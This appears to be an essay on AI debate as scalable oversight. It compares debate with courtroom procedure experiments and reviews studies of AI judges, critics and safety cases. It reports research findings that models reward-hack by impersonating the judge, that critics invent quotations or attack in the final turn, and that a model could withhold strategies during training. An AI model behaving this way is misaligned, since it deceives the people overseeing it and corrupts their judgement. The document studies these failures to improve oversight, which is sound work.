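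Without the algebra, the judge must rely on spot checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one, the organiser must check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. More checks also create more chances to reject a sound schedule by mistake. An organiser who gets 1% of checks wrong might pass a sound schedule only 38% of the time after 95 checks.

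Chen and colleagues avoid this problem for computations they call robust, where the answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. A false answer then requires many false judgements. If at least 5% of the judgements are false, 59 random checks will find one with 95% probability, however long the argument is.

Many safety cases are not robust in this sense, and a single broken step can make them fail. An investigator who checks only a sample of the steps will probably miss the broken one, while an opponent who knows where it is can point to it. This may be the best theoretical reason to want an opponent, but it applies only if the opponent can find the flaw.

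Unlike a court questioning a witness, an investigator can restore an AI system to a saved state and ask something else, so that its answer cannot depend on the other questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge this power and tests the method on robust computations built from an image classifier. The judge consulted the classifier about 76 times, whereas running the largest computation directly would have required 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that the judge does not reset.

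### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

The standard example, which again uses primes, has Alice claim that the product of two enormous primes is itself prime. Both debaters can use a fast test that shows she is wrong, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false, but Bob cannot tell which, and Alice may not know either. If he guesses, she divides the range he chose into ten more. After six rounds,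 the chance that he has picked the false statement every time is one in a million.

In safety-case terms, Bob has a rebutting defeater but cannot say which step of the argument is wrong. A reviewer could be in the same position after seeing a model misbehave in a way that a 300-page safety case rules out. A judge who rewards only specific objections would decide against that reviewer.

### Two repairs

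Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed the first repair, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. Both debaters have realistic computing power, and the one making the claim must write out the full argument in steps that a human could judge. An honest debater can then always win with a feasible amount of work. The drawback is the length of the written argument. A programmer, for example, would have to document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the full argument can be too long for an AI system to produce even when the system's own reasoning was short.

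*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets Alice break her argument into subclaims but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains only if Bob's later estimates, or the human judge in the last round, prove her right.

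In the factoring example, Bob gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice cannot do better, so she cannot show that any of his estimates is badly wrong. The range she picks probably contains no factor, in which case Bob is wrong by ten percentage points in that round and by only one percentage point in the next, so her obfuscation gains her very little. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the theoretical bound on his extra work rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round. One multiplier in that bound is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

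Honest arguments must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ should be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning that majority requires discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4.

A safety case that needs all seven of its steps has ρ = 7, because an error in any one of them breaks it. The number of debates needed to teach honesty grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, so with ρ = 7 the protocol does no better than Bob guessing which of the seven steps is wrong. If two separate lines of evidence each support the conclusion, ρ is 1, so redundancy makes a safety case easier to judge as well as stronger.

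The protocol rejects true arguments that are unstable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that its usefulness depends on stability but its safety does not. The first version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three other researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected it.

### When the judge is wrong

All of these protocols end with a judge who answers a small question, and the judge may get it wrong. Random mistakes average out over many debates, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones, which researchers call judge hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), an AI judge accepted 1,550 as the answer to a school arithmetic problem, apparently because the working was short and in the expected format. The correct answer was 12,000. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that faced no opponent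 learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced". In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI and complain that researchers have hardly examined it.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. It lets one debater, Bob, overrule the judge on any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. With ideal debaters, his opponent, Alice, can then win only with an argument that holds up whichever questions the judge gets wrong.

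It is hard to decide which questions to count. A judge may be wrong on only ten of a thousand ordinary questions, but skilled debaters could steer every dispute towards those ten. A commenter on Irving's post raised the opposite worry, that the questions that matter to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every answer Alice needs, even when she is right. A reply on the same page suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on its work and then reducing it slightly. That sets ε by how much protection is possible while the system still makes progress, which may be less than safety requires.

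Another approach is to give the judge less to decide. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions about the gap in ability, weak judges do better when two advisers try to resolve their disagreement, or isolate its exact point, than when the advisers compete.

### A safety case that relies on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show if it used debate training to make a system honest. Their example is an AI researcher that works inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection, and is reset after each job. The developer must defend four claims:

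1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays that low in use, because training continues.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theorems in this section mainly support the second claim, but the developer still needs separate evidence that the human judgements are good enough. The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy during training, for example by never making an honest counterargument so that people don't learn about it. In its summary of the paper, the UK AI Security Institute admits that nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out.

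The fourth claim depends on the number of bad actions. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions per job and 0.1% of them are bad. The developer should expect about ten bad actions and, to be cautious, assume that the system coordinates them. The claim then holds only if serious sabotage would require many more than ten. Where a single error could be disastrous, both the third and fourth claims fail. The institute itself judges that current techniques cannot support a strong argument of this kind.

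### From AI debaters to companies and critics

These theorems do not model human institutions, and a dispute between a developer and its critic violates several of their assumptions. The theorems assume that both debaters see the same material, but a critic usually has not seen the developer's logs. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody reveals the coin. The theorems also assume that the debaters are equally able and want only to win. A critic may have far less staff and computing power than the developer, and one who hopes for another contract may prefer not to win too decisively.

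The guarantees for prover-estimator debate concern average rewards over many debates, which is what matters in training. But a company might defend a safety case only a few times a year, and a false argument that usually loses could still succeed in one of those few debates. Whether a risk is acceptable is also partly a matter of values, and the UK AI Security Institute's sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements. Evidence about AI systems is often correlated too. For example, a model that recognises one test may recognise the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine such evidence.

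The rules of debate also require Alice to break down any figure that Bob disputes until the judge can check it, and she loses if she refuses. A critic who disputes a figure in a published risk report can ask the developer to break it down, but the developer is free to refuse.

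## Laboratory experiments on court procedure

Court rules determine who gathers the evidence and who questions the witnesses. Since the early 1970s, psychologists and economists have varied these rules in the laboratory to see how they affect the information that reaches the judge. The experiments are few, and most place students in an invented dispute, which lets the experimenters control which facts exist and who knows them.

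### Judges who expect guilt

The legal theorist Lon Fuller argued that adversary presentation counteracts a judge's tendency to decide too quickly based on what is familiar. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). College students judged whether a man attacked in a tavern had used more force than self-defence allowed. Half of them first heard a series of cases in which such actions were mostly unlawful, so they expected guilt. All the students then heard fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was lawful and half that it was not. In the adversary version, two people at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense" each read out one side's statements. In the other version, one person read all fifty.

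Among students who already expected guilt, significantly more convicted when one person read everything. The gap was widest partway through, when some of them had heard only the incriminating half. Having one person read everything made no significant difference to students without that expectation, according to the comparative lawyer Damaska in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review*, suggest that people discount what a partisan tells them but are less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. A company board that has approved every previous release might have a similar expectation about the next one.

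Damaska accepted these findings but denied that they concerned inquisitorial procedure. An inquisitorial judge questions the witnesses, but the judges in this experiment only listened. The students also took all fifty statements as established, so nobody had to work out what was true. In his view, the experiment was closer to a comparison of one closing speech with two. The case also had no right answer, so the students who resisted their bias may have reached the wrong verdict. Because the evidence was exactly balanced, even a slight influence could decide the result.

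He proposed a better test. Experimenters would film a staged crime, list everything a viewer could observe, and show the film to witnesses. Either an active judge or two opposing lawyers would then question the witnesses, and the experimenters would check the judge's findings against the film. They could also plant a lying witness to see how much the lie distorted the outcome.

### How hard partisans search

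Supporters of adversary procedure also say that opposing parties find more evidence. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this on 104 first-year law students, who acted as attorneys in a similar tavern case. Each student had five opportunities to buy facts from the experimenter. They paid in points they were trying to save, and each additional fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

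Half of the students were partisans, who each represented one of the two men in the fight and believed that their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters also controlled what the students found, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favoured a given side.

Partisan attorneys bought significantly more facts than neutral attorneys only when three-quarters of the evidence was against them (about 26 facts compared with 20). Pairs of partisans did not give the judge a larger number of distinct facts than pairs of neutral attorneys did, but partisans changed the balance of the evidence. The table shows the share of facts reaching the judge that favoured one side, which in the last row is the partisan's side.

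| Attorneys | When 25% of the facts found favoured that side | When 50% did | When 75% did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral attorneys | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Two opposed partisans | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| One partisan, one neutral attorney | 33% | 60% | 88% |

Unequal effort is enough to explain the shift from 25% to 36%. When two partisans faced each other, the one with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average and the one with the strong case bought 17. About 7 of the weaker side's facts (a quarter) and 13 of the stronger side's (three-quarters) would favour the side that bought them. If each side presents only those facts, the weaker side supplies 35% of what the judge hears.

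Lind and colleagues see this as protection against unrepresentative evidence. If the first facts found happen to favour one side, the other side's extra work partly corrects the impression. But when the first facts are representative, the judge underestimates the stronger case. A critic who reads a very favourable risk report is like the attorney with the weak case and has a reason to search harder. If the report is accurate, that search will make a safe system look less safe than it is. If early tests look bad, the developer has the stronger reason to keep searching, and the judge may see a dangerous system as a borderline one.

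The last row of the table resembles a review in which a developer argues for its own system and a neutral reviewer reports to the same board. The neutral attorney passed on facts for both sides, while the partisan attorney passed on almost only facts that favoured their own side, so that side gained roughly ten percentage points regardless of the evidence. A neutral reviewer's report therefore does not cancel out a developer's advocacy if the board simply adds the two together.

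Partisan attorneys hid slightly less when facing each other than when facing neutral attorneys. On a scale where 0 means passing on a representative selection of facts and 1 means passing on only favourable ones, they averaged about 0.95 against a neutral attorney and 0.85 against another partisan. Lind and colleagues suspected that partisans who faced active opposition were so eager to win that they mistook some damaging facts for helpful ones. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that a lawyer may admit a damaging fact before the opponent can reveal it, as criminal defence lawyers often do with a client's criminal record. If they are right, a developer might publish a failed test because it fears a critic already knows about it.

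Later research makes the first explanation plausible too. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to sides in a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions of the outcome leaned towards their assigned side, and a reminder that prediction requires a more neutral view did not help. A review article, *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), argues that playing an adversarial role distorts beliefs and judgements as well as the reading of evidence. A red-teamer told to attack a safety case may therefore be a poor judge of how serious its flaws are.

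Diamond and Zeisel doubt that lawyers would make the extra effort outside the laboratory. Each student had only one case, whereas a busy lawyer with a weak case might settle it and work on a better one. A small organisation that monitors several AI developers could likewise spend its time on the developer whose report looks easiest to attack.

### Private and correlated information

In *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*, Zywicki cites an experiment by Lind and colleagues as evidence that adversarial procedure is especially good at uncovering private information. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because both attorneys bought facts from the same pool and neither started with private information. In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek gave one party private information and found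 that inquisitorial procedure was better at uncovering it.

*Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with two parties and a decision-maker called the referee. The party who deserved to win was called "Mr. Right", and the other, "Mr. Wrong", knew a fact that discredited his own case. In the adversarial version, the parties had complete control over developing and presenting the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled both the inquiry and the decision, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. This design meets Damaska's main objection to the 1972 study because the inquisitorial judge now had an active role.

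Block and his colleagues then varied what Mr. Right knew. In the private-information condition, only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the damaging fact. In the correlated-information condition, Mr. Right had a clue to the fact but did not know the fact itself.

When the information was private, the inquisitorial procedure revealed the hidden fact more often and led to more accurate decisions. When a clue made the information correlated, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures. Testing only one condition would therefore have favored the procedure that did worse in the other.

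A clue helps the adversarial side because Mr. Right, who has the clue, also chooses the questions. Suppose the damaging fact could concern any of twenty subjects and there is time to ask about four. Without a clue, the questions reach the right subject 20% of the time, whoever asks them. A clue that narrows the possibilities to four raises the chance to 100% if the questioner has it. An inquisitorial referee benefits only by thinking to ask Mr. Right what he suspects.

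The example does not explain why the referee did better with private information, because nobody had a clue to use in that condition. One possible reason is that evading a question was riskier for Mr. Wrong when the person asking it would decide the case. Another is that a referee who can ask questions can follow up on an odd answer immediately, which a passive referee cannot do. The first explanation, unlike the second, implies that a neutral investigator who only advises an AI regulator would lose much of the advantage, because the developer would not be answering the person with the power to decide.

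Guerra and colleagues also mention an experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in which competition between two expert witnesses led both to tell the truth and helped jurors make better decisions. This fits the pattern for correlated information, because two experts on the same question presumably know much of the same material, so each can tell when the other is lying.

### Decisions without the decisive fact

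Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used the same data to study what the decision-makers did when the damaging fact never came out. Shin's model predicts that adversarial procedure still has an advantage in those cases if one party is better informed, because a sensible judge holds silence against whoever was more likely to have proof. The participants did not reason that way. Guerra and colleagues report that, in the version Block and Parker published in 2004, the inquisitorial decision-makers were more accurate when nobody revealed the fact.

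A developer's silence counts against it only if judges infer that it is hiding unfavorable evidence, and these judges did not reliably do so. A regulator could adopt a written rule that any safety claim without a specified test result fails, so that the official reading the case would not need to make the inference.

Block and Parker also found that decision-makers in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the amount at stake equally. If the whole amount belongs to one party, an equal split gives half of it to the wrong one. It may still feel fair to someone who has heard two confident stories and has no way to choose between them. A safety board in that position might compromise by approving a release with a few conditions, even if the right decision was to approve it outright or to stop it.

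### Spending, settlement and care

The experiments so far began once a dispute existed. Guerra and colleagues added the stages before it, because the prospect of a trial may affect how carefully people behave. They ran twelve sessions with 234 people recruited from the student pool of two Swiss universities, who played doctors and patients. A doctor could pay between 20 and 90 units, depending on the cost set for extra care, to reduce the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. Harm led to a claim for 100 units. In some rounds the two could settle, and otherwise they went to trial. At trial, each side chose how much to spend and paid that amount whether they won or lost.

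This game represented the judge only as a head start for the party who deserved to win, either a careful doctor or the patient of a careless one. That party could win despite spending up to 20 units less than the other side in the adversarial version, or up to 70 less in the inquisitorial version. Because the inquisitorial judge was always right by design, the game cannot show which procedure finds the truth, but it can show how people respond when they expect the judge's own findings to count for more.

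| Outcome | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per side, no chance to settle | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Average spending per side, after settlement failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Cases settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Careful doctors, no chance to settle | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Careful doctors, settlement possible | 50.2% | 56.8% |

The differences in spending and settlement were all statistically significant, but the comparison after failed settlement is weaker evidence because only the pairs who could not agree went to trial. The theory predicted that each side would spend 40 units in the adversarial version and 15 in the inquisitorial one, but participants spent far more in both. When settlement failed in the adversarial version, the two sides together spent about 149 units on a dispute over 100.

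In this game, that money only raised a player's chance of winning and bought no evidence. In a real safety review, some of the money would pay for tests that find flaws. Zywicki thinks that because adversary procedure costs more, its supporters must show that it reduces errors, and he doubts that they have.

The result for care is less certain. Doctors took more care in the inquisitorial version, but the difference was significant only when settlement was impossible, and not after Guerra and colleagues controlled for the cost of care. If the effect is real, a developer that expects a reviewer to find the truth would do more safety work before the review begins. Counting the flaws reviewers find would miss that benefit and might make the better system look worse.

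### Students and short cases

Diamond and Zeisel complain that the early experimenters compared exaggerated versions of the two systems. Real courts mix the two, and the best arrangement may lie between the extremes. They also doubt that college students represent the general public, particularly when the experimenters ask which procedure seems fair.

The percentages in these experiments would probably change with professional judges or higher stakes, so they can't be used to estimate how many flaws an AI review would find. The reversal that Block and his colleagues observed is more useful despite these objections, because it depends on a simple mechanism and both procedures used the same kinds of information. But Block and Parker's later findings come from the same data, so they are not an independent check on it.

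The cases were also easy to understand, since Mr. Wrong's secret plainly discredited him once someone revealed it. But a line in a developer's test logs may mean nothing to a reader who does not know how the test works, and two experts may disagree about it. We can therefore learn more from the experiments about getting hidden evidence into the open than about judging it.

### The developer and the outside critic

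An outside critic who has only a published risk report is in the same position as Mr. Right in the private-information version of the experiment. The experiment suggests that a neutral investigator would do better, provided that the investigator, like the referee, controls the inquiry and makes the decision. Block and his colleagues did not test a neutral reviewer who sees only what the developer agrees to share and so does not control the inquiry.

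Access rights could turn private information into correlated information, and a little access might be enough, since Mr. Right needed only a clue. For an AI critic, the clue could be a list of every safety test the developer had run, without the results. If the list shows six runs of a sabotage test and the risk report describes one, the critic knows to ask about the other five. Testing a released model also helps, because a critic who reproduces a failure has some idea of what the developer's records contain. In either case, the critic also needs the right to ask questions that the developer must answer.

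It matters who receives the clue, because if a developer shows its logs to an investigator in confidence, a critic who would have recognised the important entry may never see it. A regulator could have the investigator collect the records and then give the critic an index, so the critic could propose lines of questioning. This would combine the conditions in which each procedure did well, but none of these experiments tested it.

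Mr. Wrong always knew the fact he was hiding, so the experiment doesn't show how well either procedure finds flaws that the developer has also missed. The closest evidence on such flaws is Lind and colleagues' finding that partisans with a weak case bought over a quarter more facts than neutral attorneys did. However, those partisans could buy from the same supply of facts as everyone else, which a critic without access to the model cannot do.

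## Experiments with AI debaters and a judge

Since 2022, researchers have staged contests much like the court experiments, first between people and then between language models. With models, an experimenter can run hundreds of disputes in which the right answer is known. Most of these studies test whether a judge does better after hearing two opposed advocates than after hearing one.

### Debate and consultancy

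The experimenter starts with a question that has one right and one wrong answer. In debate, two copies of the same model argue for different answers over a fixed number of turns before the judge picks one. In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The experimenter usually assigns the consultant's answer at random, so a judge who always sides with the consultant is right half the time. Some studies also have the judge answer without help.

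In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use consultancy as the comparison because it imitates how developers train many AI systems, on the ratings of people who see one model's answer with nobody to contradict it. Consultancy also resembles a company board reading a safety case that only the developer has written.

The judge must be at a disadvantage, or would have nothing to learn from the debaters. Early experimenters created this disadvantage by hiding a text from the judge. Others use a weaker model or a person with no expertise in the subject as the judge.

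### Hidden texts

In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not make human judges more accurate on hard reading-comprehension questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the whole story while the judge saw only the passages they quoted, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in the consultancies with human experts came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

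Khan and colleagues repeated the hidden-text design with language models in 2024, and non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with stronger consultants. Part of that contrast arose because the AI judge too readily accepted the consultant's answer. It did so about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and judge accuracy still rose as the debaters improved.

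The gains were smaller when Kenton and colleagues (2024) used questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden from the judge. According to *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, which reports a replication with similar results, they found that debate slightly outperformed consultancy but improved on the judge answering alone for only one of the four judges tested.

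Much of the early benefit therefore came from getting evidence to the judge, the task Block and his colleagues studied with their hidden fact. Both debaters had read the same story, so each could expose the other's selective quotation. An outside critic with only the published report would lack the source material needed to do this.

### Judges who already have a view

A judge's starting beliefs may affect the verdict as much as the evidence does. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The judges gave an answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. They could question the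 models, which had reference sources to cite.

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of their participants began with a false general belief about the subject. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

| Study and procedure | Right before | Right after |
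|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The COVID-19 result comes from 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Debate helped mostly because fewer judges abandoned correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Sceptics were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy (69.0% against 64.3%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

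The second study divided its 507 participants among five conditions. The percentages for the basic debate condition are consistent with a group of 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. This improvement was significant (p = 0.028), but the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain may reflect an unlucky start. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Both studies found an effect in the same direction, but the first gives a better estimate of its size.

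Average accuracy also hides large differences between cases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges' accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across four mystery stories. Judges who based their decision mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges, but few judges cited such evidence and the stories differed in difficulty. No kind of reasoning protected judges from the biases the experiment tested.

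Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced the human judge with a model. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Rahman and colleagues got more encouraging results. Debate beat consultancy for every type of AI judge they tried, and GPT-4o, playing a person with a given background and beliefs, reached 78.5%, above the human judges. All of these judges are older models, and the disagreement between the studies is a reason to test any AI judge before relying on it.

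Several judges can do better than one if they don't confer before giving their verdicts. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate verdicts after a debate, weighting each by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion added nothing to what people had already gained from the debate. In panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority often gave in during discussion, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. A safety board could guard against this by having its members record their verdicts before they meet.

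### An adviser who is usually right

In consultancy, a coin toss decides whether the lone adviser defends the truth, which makes the adviser less trustworthy than most real ones. In the COVID-19 data, judges finished with the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it did not, based on the session counts that Rahman and colleagues give. If those rates stayed the same, a consultant who defended the truth in more than about 70% of cases would have matched or beaten debate.

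Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the more realistic situation. They told 192 people that a model was correct most of the time but not always, and gave each of them four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read arguments, written by the model, for both possible answers. All participants could then question the model freely.

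Reading both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Participants who did so finished with 73% accuracy, the others with 69%, and the model alone scored 75%. But people who had read both arguments leaned less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. That last result comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned, so it needs repeating.

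If this result holds, it matters more for safety claims than the overall average does. Suppose nine in ten of a developer's claims are true. A board that approves all of them will be right 90% of the time but catch no flaws. An opposing argument helps that board only on the one claim in ten that is false, so a study that reports overall accuracy could easily miss the benefit.

### What one independent critique adds

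A critic who is required to object will object even to correct work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes experiments in which the critic could either agree or object. One model wrote a computer program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model read the solution and said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and the experimenters checked its verdict against test cases for the program or the hidden answer to the puzzle.

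Their comparison was also fairer than the usual one. In open consultancy, the model defends its own answer, so it never has to argue for one it would reject. The judge could read the whole problem and solution in both versions, so any benefit from the critic had to come from better checking, not from revealing hidden text.

The table gives the gain in points of macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Plain accuracy can overrate a judge that approves solutions too readily. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution for itself, in a sample of the cases where its verdict was right.

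| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains were statistically significant and the last two were not. When the judge had simpler instructions, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more cautious estimate. Where debate helped, judges endorsed incorrect solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In a safety review, that would mean finding more flaws with about the same number of false alarms.

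A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the same research, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the same three pairings. They also added mathematics problems, which brought the total to five successes in eight pairings.

Elasky and colleagues use two conditions to explain why some pairings succeeded and others failed. The first is that the critic must be better at spotting errors than the judge is when reading the solution alone. The second, that the stronger model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, held in every pairing but did not predict success on its own. In the two failed pairings, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, so it could add little to what the judge found alone.

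The judge must also check the criticism. The gpt-oss judge usually worked through the problem when it saw only the proposer's argument. When a critic's argument was included, it rarely did so and instead summarised the disagreement. A board would make the same mistake if it recorded an objection without investigating it.

The evidence for this second condition is thinner. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate them. The checking rates also come only from correct verdicts, and judges behaved differently when the critic was wrong. In the largest Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) dropped from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The problems the critic got wrong were probably harder, but Elasky and Nakasako suspect that much of the judging was rubber-stamping.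 If so, most of the benefit came from having a better critic, whose verdict the judge mainly passed on.

Almost all the gain from debate came from one independent reading of the answer. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the first critique reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant to defend the solution did not close the gap on code.

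For safety reviews, this suggests spending money on one competent critic with time to study the case, before paying for several rounds of argument. The result may not apply to a developer's right of reply. The proposer and critic in the experiment saw the same material, so a reply could not add new facts, but a developer answering an outside critic can often produce a test result the critic has never seen.

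### Critics trained to win

The models in those studies were not rewarded for winning, as they would be in training. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the effect of such rewards in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker model, which stayed fixed throughout training, judged its solutions. In one version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided.

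Without the critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, a form of reward hacking. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its approval of the solutions kept rising while their accuracy fell.

With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, which was only slightly higher than the 72.6% peak without it. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic helped mainly by keeping the judge useful for longer. That could matter to a regulator who reviews the same developer every few months, because the developer will learn which arguments get approved.

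The experiment also gave the critic two different sets of instructions but the same incentive, a reward that rose as the judge rejected more of the solver's work. One set made the critic an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws. The other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, and it quibbled over the wording of problems in the same way under either set of instructions.

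The finding concerns models under heavy training, and human reviewers have reputations and professional standards that the models lacked. But it suggests that calling a reviewer neutral will achieve little if the reviewer's income depends on whether they find fault.

A critic can also fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate because long answers swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Against a deliberately weakened judge, even a critic with a word limit invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy.

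*Research update* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a similar experiment. Solutions became more accurate during training, and with a weak judge their accuracy improved more than it did under consultancy, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to denounce everything in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

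Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, faced no penalty for a false objection and had the last word. They suggest penalising objections that the solver can show are spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Their comparison of debate with consultancy is tentative, because the published results come from a single training run for each version and they had worked harder on the instructions for debate.

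It is unclear how much it helps to train the critic to win. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitates training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that do best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way reduced accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. A critic asked once for its objections did nearly as well as one whose most damaging critiques were selected from many.

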